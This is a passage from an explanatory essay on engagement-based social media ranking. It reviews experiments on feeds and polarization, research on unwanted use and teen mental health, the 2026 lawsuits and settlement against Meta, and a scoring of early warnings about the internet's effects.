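| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value |
| Add news | Inserted articles from 95 credible outlets of varied politics |

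Together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. Assuming a normal distribution, a randomly chosen treated person would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 50.8% of the time. On the 100-point scale, the gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 degrees, or two and a half years' worth of the long-term increase, partly because people cooled toward their own side. Individually, only the second ranking and the added news had significant effects, of 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations.

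These results call for caution, partly because the researchers tested ten main outcomes and found significant changes in three. If the rankings had no effect and the ten tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one result at the 5% level, the level the polarization result reached. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although those who dropped out did not differ measurably from the rest. However, the estimated effects of all five alternative rankings were in the same direction, and the effect size is close to what earlier experiments found. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so changing the whole service might have a larger effect.

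None of the alternatives reduced support for partisan violence. The experiment also does not show that engagement ranking had made people more hostile, because adding news to a feed could improve people's attitudes even if the original order had done no harm. It does establish that the order and choice of posts can affect partisan feeling, which the Meta studies had left in doubt.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

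Everyone in the Meta experiment began with a ranked feed, so it tested only the effect of removing one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of adding one. X let its users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 24% of them had been using the chronological feed.

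This produced two comparisons. Among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, some stayed on it and others switched to the ranked feed. Among the 3,759 who had used the ranked feed, some stayed on it and others switched to the chronological feed. The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
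| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. Switching on moved an index of all the policy and news questions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Most of the movement seems to have been among Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people said they supported.

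Posts that the researchers classified as conservative were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts from news organizations were 58% less common, and posts from political activists were 27% more common.

It may seem odd that switching the algorithm on changed opinions if switching it off did not change them back. The explanation that Gauthier and colleagues favour is that people who switched on came across conservative activists, followed them, and would have kept seeing their posts in a chronological feed. One can write this as

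A = a + bR + cF

where A is how conservative a person's opinions are, R is 1 for a ranked feed and 0 for a chronological one, and F is the number of activists the person follows. Switching on adds b, and also adds c for each new activist followed. Switching off subtracts only b, because the person still follows the same accounts. Suppose that b is zero, that each activist moves a woman's opinions by 0.2 points, and that the ranked feed leads her to follow five of them. Switching on moves her by one point, and switching off later moves her by nothing. If researchers begin to observe her only after she has followed the five, they will conclude that the algorithm has no effect.

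The researchers found some evidence of this. After seven weeks, posts from conservative accounts would have been 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of those who had not. But this figure comes from the minority who ran the researchers' browser extension. The experiment also led only about 4 in 100 people to follow conservative accounts, which seems too few to explain a 7-point shift in views of Zelensky, though both estimates are imprecise enough that the true figures could match. Opinions may also persist simply because people persuaded by a post do not necessarily change their minds again when such posts stop.

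The asymmetry may also have arisen because the two groups were different kinds of people. The chronological feed was not X's default, so its users had chosen it, and they were somewhat older and better educated. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but people who like to control what they see might also react differently when they lose that control. A cleaner test would assign half of a group of people who had never used either feed to a ranked feed, then later switch some of them to the chronological feed.

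If the explanation is right, the null results of the Meta studies are compatible with a large earlier effect, since participants had used ranked feeds for years and may have followed pages because of them. The results are just as compatible with no earlier effect, and an experiment on X in 2023 cannot show which was true of Facebook.

The findings partly support Zittrain, because a platform's ranking shifted political opinions and few users could have noticed. But digital gerrymandering requires an owner with an ideological purpose. Elon Musk had bought the company the year before but did not publicly endorse Trump until July 2024. Gauthier and colleagues note that earlier research had found Twitter's ranking favouring right-wing content before Musk owned it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm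 moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thought the shift was probably a by-product of ranking for attention. He added that the same method could favour the left in another country or year.

### What happens when people leave

Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments in which researchers paid people to leave Facebook. Leaving before the 2018 midterm elections reduced political polarization. Leaving before the 2020 election reduced reported support for Trump relative to his opponent, but by too little to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

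These results fit the explanation based on followed accounts, because people who leave Facebook lose the pages they follow as well as the ranking. They also show that some political views can change within a few weeks, so the null results for chronological feeds cannot be due only to people's stubbornness. But people who deactivate Facebook also lose its advertisements, groups and arguments with relatives, and have more time for television or friends. Any of these could explain the change, so deactivation studies test social media as a whole and provide little evidence about ranking in particular.

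### Effects on politicians, publishers and whole networks

All these experiments compare two groups with different feeds on the same platform at the same time, so any effect that ranking has on both groups cancels out. For example, the Polish party that blamed Facebook's formula for its negative posts sent those posts to all its followers, whichever feed they had.

Suppose ranking causes parties to raise the negative share of their posts from 50% to 80%, and the ranked feed then favors these posts slightly, so that 84% of the party posts its users see are negative. If a researcher moves some users to a chronological feed, 80% of the party posts they see will be negative, and the experiment will measure an effect of 4 percentage points. The full effect of ranking is 34 points, but the experiment misses 30 of them because the change in what parties post affects both groups.

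Opinions can spread in the same way. If a ranked feed makes one person angrier, his friends with chronological feeds will read his angry posts. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's article that journalists and politicians use X heavily and repeat what they find there in newspapers and parliamentary debates. X's ranking could therefore influence people who have never opened an account.

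The experiments cannot detect these possible effects, so they leave open whether the effects exist. The effects could even go in the opposite direction, if a party's insults drive moderate voters off the platform and leave them calmer. Finding out requires a change that affects a whole population, or at least a small imitation of one.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built such an imitation. Hundreds of participants took turns viewing a list of news items, clicking on one, and choosing whether to "highlight" it, much like liking or sharing a post. Their choices changed the order that the next person saw. In the neutral version, only clicks counted and everyone shared one list. In the other version, a highlight added 100 times as much to an item's popularity as a click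 did, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants each had a separate list, affected only by their own group's choices.

People with extreme views highlighted more, so the items they liked rose, and people with more moderate views then clicked on those items because they were near the top. Participants in this version chose more extreme and more polarized news. This is good evidence that the feedback can work as critics had described. But the researchers chose extreme settings, tested both changes together, and measured only what people clicked on, not whether their opinions changed.

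Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018 affected everyone at once. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for engagement*, used surveys from Italy and the United States to compare people who got political information online, particularly from Facebook, with people who did not. They calculated

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

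Subtracting the change among non-users is meant to remove whatever changed for everybody. If extremism rose by 5 points among users and 2 points among non-users, the estimated effect would be 3 points. The researchers found that people who relied on the internet became more likely to hold extreme positions, and more hostile to the other side, than people who did not.

This method can capture changes in what parties and publishers post, which the Meta experiments could not. If newspapers copied what did well on Facebook, non-users would have been affected too, and the estimate would be too low. A weakness of the method is that people chose for themselves whether to use Facebook. Italy held a general election in March 2018, two months after the change, and a heated campaign might have affected people who follow politics online more than those who do not, regardless of how Facebook ranked its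 posts. Germano and colleagues also found signs that the rise in extreme positions did not begin immediately, so even a nationwide experiment might have to run longer than three months to detect it.

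## Warnings that engagement is not what users want, from 2013 to the trials of 2026

Most early critics of recommenders worried about their effects on citizens and elections. From 2013, some people in the industry and in recommender research argued that clicks and hours spent record what people do on impulse, which may be neither what they want nor good for them. In 2026, related complaints about harm to children succeeded in court.

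### A slide deck at Google

Tristan Harris came to Google when it bought his start-up, and later joined the Gmail team. He recalled in *Questioning What You Do* (2017) that the designers discussed how to make e-mail more engaging but never asked when it improved anyone's life. He decided to leave, but first made a presentation called "A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention", which he thought might get him fired.

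In the 2013 deck, which a website later transcribed as *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)*, Harris listed five human weaknesses that products can exploit. People misjudge how long something will take, so they open a notification to see a photograph of themselves and end up spending 20 minutes. They keep checking when rewards come unpredictably, as gamblers do at slot machines, and Harris called endless feeds "attention casinos". They fear missing something important, they act without thinking when nothing slows them down, and they give in to urges more easily under stress.

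Harris also explained why companies would not stop on their own. Suppose a teenager spends an hour a day on each of two video apps. If one app adds a stopping point, the teenager may spend 20 fewer minutes on it but ten more on the other. The first company would lose a third of its viewing time, and the teenager would get back only ten minutes. Harris called this an arms race and thought only very large companies could end it, by setting standards for everyone.

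Harris wanted Google to bundle notifications into digests, hold back those that were not urgent, make temptations harder to reach and create a team for design ethics. He believed Google's incentives were fortunate because it made money by answering searches and letting people get on with their lives. That described YouTube poorly, which Google owned and which had switched to ranking by watch time the year before. One of his examples was a person who clicks on a related video and is still watching YouTube at three in the morning.

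Harris sent the deck to about ten people. The next morning 150 colleagues had it open at the same time, and later that day 450 did. Larry Page, who ran Google, heard about it in three meetings. An executive then let Harris study ethical design, which he did for about three years under a title he chose, "design ethicist".

He left in 2016 to campaign under the name Time Well Spent. According to Deutsche Telekom's *Vita Tristan Harris*, a speaker's biography, Zuckerberg adopted the phrase as a goal for Facebook in January 2018, and Apple and Google announced tools for managing screen time that year. But Facebook switched that January to "meaningful social interactions", a change its own researchers soon blamed for rewarding quarrels. The phone tools let people set limits they could immediately override.

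The deck explained the mechanism well but was otherwise weak as a forecast. Harris mostly described harm he thought was already happening, offered a few statistics about texting as evidence, and gave no rate or date. He wrote more about notifications than about ranking. Still, the deck is a warning with a known date, and it reached the top of Google.

### What a click leaves out

Two computer scientists, Ekstrand and Willemsen, later applied the objection directly to recommenders in *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (2016). They observed that developers had largely replaced ratings and surveys with recorded behaviour, and ignored what people said when it conflicted with what they did. They conceded that developers had good reasons for this, since behavioural data is plentiful and predicts future behaviour well, and an engineer with experience at Netflix had found it better than stated opinions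 "almost always".

Their argument concerns the remaining cases. Suppose a man says that he wants to watch documentaries but spends his evenings on videos of car crashes. He may be wrong about his own tastes, in which case the software serves him well by suggesting more of them. Or he may dislike the habit and want to break it, in which case every such suggestion makes that harder. His viewing record is the same either way, so the company cannot learn which is true by collecting more of it.

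Neil Hunt of Netflix had made a similar admission at the field's main conference in 2014. According to Ekstrand and Willemsen, he said the company's key measure, whether people watched, could not distinguish between people who got value from the service and people who were addicted to it.

Ekstrand and Willemsen wanted companies to ask users about their goals, let them choose between algorithms, and judge recommenders by surveys as well as behaviour. They suggested a "must read" flag for friends whose posts a user never wanted to miss. They acknowledged that users may not know what they want until someone shows them a few possibilities.

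The paper contains no measurements of harm and is better read as a criticism of a method than as a prediction. It does have a testable implication, which is that engagement ranking will sometimes select what people say they do not want. Milli and colleagues later found this for political posts on Twitter.

### How much use people would rather avoid

If people use social media more than they want to, they should be willing to restrict their own future use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in 2020 on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones (*Digital Addiction*, 2022). They studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They defined addiction as habit formation, where using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow, combined with a self-control problem, where a person uses it more than they would have chosen in advance.

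The researchers measured habit by offering a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They measured self-control by giving another randomly chosen group an app for setting daily limits that people usually could not override immediately.

| Treatment | Period | Reduction in minutes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | While it lasted | 56 |
| Payment | First three weeks afterwards | 19 |
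| Payment | Next three weeks | 12 |
| Optional limits | Twelve weeks | 22 |

People who had been paid to use the apps less still used them less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if use is partly habit. The limits are stronger evidence of what users want, because nobody was paid to set them. Of the people offered limits, 78% set ones that constrained their use, and they kept those limits to the end.

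The 22 minutes were 16% of daily use. Allcott and colleagues also used a model to estimate that eliminating self-control problems would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, in the long run. The long-run effect is larger than the initial one because using an app less today weakens the habit, which reduces use again tomorrow.

The 22 minutes were therefore measured, while the 31% depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. The researchers also caution that participants had volunteered, that the pandemic had begun, and that the surveys guided people through setting limits. Adjusting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate.

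This is good evidence for Harris's claim that time spent overstates benefit, at least for adults. It is much weaker evidence about ranking, because the six apps included web browsers and the experiment did not vary how any feed chose its posts. Messages from friends or boredom could account for some of the unwanted time. Participants who were paid used the apps less and reported better concentration, but their happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

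### The dispute over teenagers' mental health

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Part of his evidence is that the rise began as most teenagers were getting smartphones and was steeper among girls, who use social media more. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed the book in *Nature*, replied that most studies find small, mixed or no effects. She also argued that where depression and heavy use go together, the depression may have come first.

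Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being (a correlation of about 0.06). Haidt and others object that this measure combines social media with television and other screens. A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a minority. If social media made one teenager in fifty ill, the correlation could still be small, but 400,000 out of 20 million teenagers would be ill.

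Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin come closer to showing cause in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). They compared American colleges that Facebook opened to at different times between 2004 and 2006. After Facebook reached a college, students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations relative to students at colleges still waiting. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that students compared themselves with others. Facebook did not adopt engagement ranking until 2009, so the ranking cannot have caused this effect.

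These studies make it plausible that social media does a small amount of harm on average and more to some teenagers. They do not show how much of that harm would remain if the same teenagers had a chronological feed.

### Foreseeability in negligence law

A court can decide one person's case without settling that scientific dispute. Someone suing for negligence must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused an injury. The injury must also have been foreseeable: a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected this general kind of harm to this class of people, though not necessarily the particular accident. A shop that leaves water on its floor is responsible when a customer slips, even if nobody could have predicted which customer or when.

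In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. P has to be the probability that someone could have estimated beforehand.

Suppose a company could redesign a feed for $10 million, and its research suggests that without the redesign, one in 1,000 of its five million teenage users will need treatment costing $20,000 each. The expected loss is $100 million, so failing to redesign the feed would be careless. If the company had reason to expect harm to only one in 20,000, the expected loss would be $5 million and it could reasonably leave the feed alone. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it explains why lawyers look for a company's internal research.

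The legal test is easier to meet than the historical test for foresight because it doesn't require anyone to have made a dated prediction that could have failed. It is harder in another respect, because a plaintiff has to persuade the jury that the product injured her in particular. If Fischhoff was right about hindsight, knowing that the injury happened will also make it look more predictable to jurors than it was.

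### What Meta's records show

EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, reports that the states suing Meta relied heavily on the company's internal research and messages. Court filings that Reuters covered in November 2025 describe one example, a 2020 project called Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week. The participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the result.

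Meta said the method was flawed because bad publicity about the company had affected participants' answers. The objection is reasonable, since people who give up Facebook know they have done so and may expect to feel better. But at least one Meta employee thought the finding was valid, and Allcott and colleagues cite outside experiments that also found social media can lower well-being.

An earlier document from Haugen's collection, a 2019 slide about Instagram, said, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and it reflected their own beliefs about the cause. Meta replied that body image was the only one of twelve problems for which more affected girls said Instagram made things worse than said it made them better. Even on Meta's reading, its own staff had given managers reason by 2019 to expect harm to some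 girls.

Meta denies that it neglected them. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, distinguished in testimony between clinical addiction and "problematic use", and in August defended the company's record on child safety. Meta also points to the teen accounts with automatic protections that it introduced in 2024, and says that no single app can explain something as complex as teenage mental health.

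### The verdicts of March 2026

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. The jury found that Meta had hidden the full extent of the harm its apps did to mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The state had sued in 2023 after investigators created a profile for an invented 13-year-old girl, which they said soon attracted sexual material and approaches from predators. The verdict mainly concerned what Meta had told the public, so it did not depend on foreseeability as negligence law defines it.

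A Los Angeles jury did decide a negligence claim the next day, finding that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court called K.G.M., said she had become addicted to both services as a child and that they had contributed to her depression and distress about her body. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta's lawyers blamed her troubled home life, and Google argued that YouTube was a streaming service, not social media.

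The jurors found both companies negligent in designing their services and in failing to warn about the danger. They awarded $6 million, half of it as punishment, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. The sum was tiny for either company, but the case was a "bellwether", one that courts try early to learn how juries may respond to thousands of similar claims.

On 9 June a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and a month later AP (2026) reported that Meta had appealed. The next plaintiff, a Florida teenager, settled with the other three companies and then dropped his case against Meta days before trial (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). In late October Meta settled another Los Angeles case during jury selection, leaving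 Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

In New Mexico, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta on 6 August to pay another $567 million, mostly to treat young people. He called its platforms a "significant contributing factor" in the state's youth mental health crisis. But he declined to make Meta change its algorithms because such an order might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

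### The settlement with 47 states

Meta settled the largest case with 47 states on 26 August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, before a jury could decide it. The judge approved the agreement that day. The states had accused Meta of designing features that made children use its apps compulsively, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years.

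Meta (2026), which also counts Texas, puts the total at about $18 billion but says that only $12.7 billion is certain. The rest depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. The certain part averages $1.27 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

Several of the design terms, which apply to users under 18, resemble what Harris had asked Google to do in 2013:

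| Harris's request | Term of the settlement |
|---|---|
| Hold back notifications that are not urgent | Most notifications are off during school hours |
| Leave enough friction for people to think | A prompt appears after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and teenagers can turn off autoplay |
| Help people foresee how long they will stay | Prompts appear when the day's use reaches 60 and 90 minutes |

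Other terms go further by limiting teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and blocking their feeds between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees to lift the limits. Meta will also hide like counts and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. An independent auditor will check that it complies. If YouTube and TikTok join, the limit will fall to an hour per app and the night block will grow to nine hours.

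Meta justified this condition by saying that teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another. This is the arms race Harris described, though Meta also has an obvious interest in its rivals losing the same hours.

Few of these terms affect ranking. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that is not personalized, and parents can require it, but by default Meta may still order posts by predicted engagement during the two hours. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, observes that both sides compromise in a settlement. Meta accepted these terms to end the trial, and no jury found that it should have foreseen the harms the states alleged.

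All of these cases concerned minors and the design or safety of products. The Los Angeles judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of posts and videos, because Section 230 protects them from such claims. No plaintiff had to show that Meta should have expected adults to grow more hostile to the opposing political party or to believe false news, and a study of girls' body image would not be evidence of that. The refugees who tried to hold Meta responsible for spreading hatred lost their appeal five weeks after the March verdicts.

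## How accurate the warnings were

Lanier, Sunstein and Pariser are known for worrying about what the internet would do to people. Other informed people's expectations at the time help show how unusual those worries were.

### What experts expected

In autumn 2004, a few months after Facebook began, the Pew Internet & American Life Project and Elon University asked technology experts about fourteen predictions for the next ten years. *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reported the answers of 1,286 people.

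One prediction, which closely followed Sunstein's argument, was that by 2014 "most people will use the internet in a way that filters out information" at odds with their political and social views. This would "further polarize political discourse" and make consensus on public problems "difficult or impossible". Only 32% of respondents agreed, while 37% disagreed, 13% challenged the statement, and 18% gave no answer.

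The experts worried more about extremists. Another prediction was that "groups of zealots in politics, in religion, and in groups advocating violence" would solidify, and that "their numbers will increase by 2014 as tight personal networks flourish online". Of the experts, 48% agreed, 22% disagreed, 11% challenged the statement and 19% did not answer.

These figures describe only the people who replied. The organizers invited experts they had picked, many of whom had made public predictions about the internet in the early 1990s, and asked them to forward the invitation. About half had been online before 1993, and these early enthusiasts may have been more hopeful than other informed people.

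Many explained their answers, and Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* published some of their comments on filtering. The sociologist Barry Wellman thought that other views would still reach people through conversations and personal networks. Alexandra Samuel, a researcher at Harvard, pointed out that people also go online as Red Sox fans and Labrador owners, and that politics always comes up in such groups. Bornali Halder of the World Development Movement, a campaign group, however, saw filtering already under way in Amazon's suggestions, which always stayed close to what the customer had just bought.

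Two anonymous comments now look remarkable. One respondent expected that most people would not understand filtering technology or choose their own filters, and that information would reach them filtered in "surreptitious and insidious" ways. Pariser's book made a similar complaint seven years later. Another respondent agreed that people would filter but doubted that this would polarize them, suspecting instead that exposure to opposing views, which the mass media tended to exaggerate, polarized people and that "ignorance could engender tolerance". But these are two comments among dozens, chosen with hindsight.

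The sceptics were right about filtering, since later studies found that most people still came across opposing views. But some had poor reasons for their view, such as B. Keith Fulton, a vice president at Verizon, who expected the level of political debate to rise as more people went online.

The prediction about zealots is harder to judge. Fred Hapgood, a science writer, complained that it was unclear whether the number of zealots would grow or only the number of groups. He expected only the number of groups to grow. In Elon University's *The 2004 Surveys*, which collects the comments on this question, a consultant warned that "nutcases" who would once have been isolated could now meet. Bob Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet networking standard, thought the internet would weaken such groups. An anonymous respondent thought smart zealots would stay offline, because the internet would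 lead the authorities to them. The Islamic State's online recruiting in 2014 fits the prediction, but one movement does not show that the number of zealots had grown overall.

Pew and Elon repeated the exercise with different questions. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) reports that in 2007–08, 56% of respondents rejected the idea that the internet would make people much more tolerant by 2020. One of them, the digital strategist Christine Boese, wrote that the technology was producing "greater polarization of extremes, and less of the middle". She reasoned that bigots found more support for their views online than face to face. When the researchers interviewed her in 2020, she said that algorithmic feeds had not been a powerful social force when she made the prediction, and that what followed had greatly surprised her.

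Respondents were more optimistic about private life. According to Pew Research Center's *Overview of responses*, 85% of 895 people surveyed in the winter of 2009–10 expected that by 2020 the internet would have been mostly good for their own friendships, marriages and other relationships. *The Future of the Internet* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) reports that 76% in the same survey expected it to make people smarter and better at making choices. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued for that view, told Vogels and colleagues in 2020 that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion.

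Later rounds were more divided. In one Pew Research Center survey, 53% of respondents expected the analysis of very large data sets to be a huge positive for society by 2020, and 39% expected it to be a big negative. Of the 1,302 people Pew asked in summer 2016 about the effect of algorithms over the next decade, 38% thought the good would outweigh the harm, 37% thought the reverse, and 25% expected an even balance. In 2019, 49% of 979 respondents expected technology to weaken democracy by 2030, and 33% expected it to strengthen democracy, according to Pew's *Many Tech Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy*.

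The surveys show that in 2004 people who knew the internet well had already considered the main political worries and disagreed about them, so those who dismissed the worries were not unusually careless. The figures do not establish a steady loss of faith in the internet, because the respondents changed from round to round and the same person could expect it to help a marriage but harm an election.

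### Hopes and alarms that failed

Some people confidently predicted the opposite of what the critics feared. According to Elon University, Negroponte wrote in *Being Digital* that the digital age would triumph because it was "decentralizing, globalizing, harmonizing, and empowering". In *Being Global*, an undated lecture, he expected that access for children, poorer nations and marginalized people would bring "global understanding and peace".

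The best-known forecast of this kind came from the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010. Wael Ghonim, a Google marketing manager who had helped organize the Egyptian protests, said, "If you want to free a society give them Internet access" (Weintraub, 2011, *Google Executive calls Egypt Revolution 2.0*). President Hosni Mubarak resigned the next day. About five years later, in MIT Technology Review's *Remaking Social Media for the Next Revolution*, Ghonim said, "I was wrong." Mubarak had largely ignored the internet, but the government in power by then used it to drown out dissidents with propaganda and terrorize people who spoke out.

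Ghonim's forecast was at least clear enough to be proved wrong, since a single country with good internet access and no freedom would refute it. Many experts shared the hope. Pew Research Center's *Digital Life in 2025* (2014) reports that more peaceful uprisings like those of the Arab Spring were a common prediction in a survey of 2,558 people that ended in January 2014. Tim Bray, a veteran software developer, expected conspiracy theories to "recede to dark corners" where nice people don't go.

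Some pessimistic forecasts also seem to have been wrong. In the 2004 survey, two-thirds of respondents agreed that at least one "devastating attack" would hit US information networks or the power grid within ten years, making it the most widely supported of the survey's fourteen predictions. By autumn 2014, criminals and foreign governments had stolen a great deal of American data, but no attack had disabled the networks or the grid for long. However, "devastating" is vague, and better defences may have helped prevent such an attack.

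Good warnings in the 2014 survey were hard to tell from bad ones in advance. An anonymous security architect predicted that dirty tricks on social media would become increasingly common in election campaigns, which fits what Russia's Internet Research Agency did in 2016. Llewellyn Kriel, the head of a media services company, predicted that by 2025 terrorism would be a daily reality and cyber-terrorism "commonplace". Cyber-terrorism did not become commonplace, though cybercrime did. Neither forecaster gave numbers or much evidence, so a legislator reading both in 2014 would have had little reason to believe one over the other.

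### Scoring the critics

The table below scores thirteen warnings. It leaves out documents that mainly repeated earlier warnings or described harm that had already happened, such as the 2019 report by British MPs. Specificity is high if the critic said which group would be hurt and made a claim that could clearly have turned out to be wrong, medium if the critic did only one of these, and low if the critic did neither.

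"Held" means that the harm occurred roughly as described. "Partly held" means that only part of it occurred, or that it occurred in a different way. "Failed" means that the harm did not occur or was far smaller than predicted. Each warning is scored on its own claim, which often was not about engagement ranking.

| Warning | Mechanism named | Harm named | Specificity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
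| Lanier, 1995 | Advertisers manipulate the software that filters for people | A distorted view of the world and narrower tastes | Medium | Partly held |
| Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1996–97 | People choose contacts like themselves | Fragmentation | Medium | Unresolved |
| Maes, late 1990s | Software selects news by past reading | An ever narrower selection of news | Medium | Failed |
| Sunstein, 2001 | Like-minded people reinforce one another, and rumours cascade | Extremism and false beliefs | Medium | Partly held |
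| Pariser, 2011 | Software selects by past behaviour | Loss of opposing views and shared facts | Medium | Failed |
| DARPA, 2011 | Adversaries run organized campaigns | Deception | Low | Partly held |
| World Economic Forum, 2013 | False stories spread faster than corrections | Panic and violence | Low | Held |
| Activists in Myanmar, 2013–15 | Facebook leaves hate and rumours online | Mass violence against Muslims | High | Held |
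| Harris, 2013 | Products exploit habit and impulse | Time that users would rather not have spent | Medium | Held |
| Zittrain, 2014 | A platform's owner reminds only one side to vote | A tilted election | Low | Unresolved |
| Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016 | Software learns from clicks and ignores stated wishes | Recommendations that users do not want | Medium | Held |
| Chaslot and Tufekci, 2016–18 | Ranking by watch time favours extreme videos | Radicalized viewers | Medium | Unresolved |
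| A team at Facebook, 2018 | Ranking exploits people's attraction to divisiveness | More and more divisive content | Medium | Unresolved |

Several of these scores are open to dispute. Maes and Pariser described a real effect, but both expected it to be far larger than Facebook's researchers later measured. Pariser's other prediction, that serious news would lose out to pleasant posts, remains untested.

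Sunstein's warning is scored "partly held" because false rumours did cascade, and because a small fringe seeks out the false news and extremist videos that most people rarely see. "Failed" would also be a reasonable score. Americans have become more hostile to the opposing party, as he feared, but few of them live in the isolation he thought would cause it.

The Myanmar activists' warning counts as "held" because the violence struck the people they had named and Facebook had, as they complained, left hateful posts online. Nobody has measured how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook. A reader who thinks the warning was mainly about Facebook's influence, rather than the danger to Muslims, might therefore prefer "partly held".

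Chaslot and Tufekci's warning stays unresolved because nearly all the tests of YouTube came after it changed its recommendations in January 2019.

Two of the four warnings that proved accurate deserve less credit than the table suggests. The World Economic Forum's was almost certain to prove accurate, and Harris's described existing problems more than it predicted future ones.

### Direction, detail and size

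The early critics predicted the direction of change more accurately than its cause. Sunstein, like Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, expected people to grow apart because they would avoid each other. American partisans did grow apart, but they continued to see plenty of each other's news. The direction was fairly easy to predict, even without knowing anything about the internet, because affective polarization in the United States had been rising since long before social media.

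Few of the thirteen warnings blamed engagement ranking. Pariser came close in 2011, and the others that blamed it date from 2016 or later. Of these, only Ekstrand and Willemsen's warning proved correct, and it was about what users want, not about effects on society.

People close to the systems usually gave more detailed warnings, but gave them later. Lanier wrote fourteen years before Facebook's switch to engagement ranking and could only guess who would run the software. The activists in Myanmar had specific posts to show Facebook two to four years before the massacres. Facebook's own researchers had the best data, but mostly reported harm that had already begun. A critic can hardly be precise about a system that nobody has built, so the most convincing warnings came when change was already difficult.

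Maes is an exception because she was both early and exact. Her expertise helped her understand the mechanism, but not how strong the effect would be among people who also had friends, television and other websites.

Most critics seem to have expected larger effects than researchers later measured, though none of the thirteen gave a numerical forecast for the whole population. Sunstein's "iron logic" and Tufekci's description of a powerful radicalizing instrument suggest large effects. But Chen and colleagues tracked what a group of Americans watched and found that few of them viewed any extremist channel, and reordering feeds for six months changed affective polarization only slightly.

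That comparison is somewhat unfair to the critics. Most experiments last only a few months and miss any effects that come through politicians and publishers. Most of the research is also American, while the worst violence was in Myanmar, where it was as bad as the activists had feared. The evidence therefore counts strongly against large, quick effects on typical American users, but much less against slow effects, or effects on small groups or in countries with weak moderation.

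### How choosing cases afterwards distorts the score

Four of the thirteen warnings held and three partly held. The table contains warnings that people still discuss, and people are more likely to discuss a warning that seems to have come true, so these results don't show that about half of all warnings about the internet come true.

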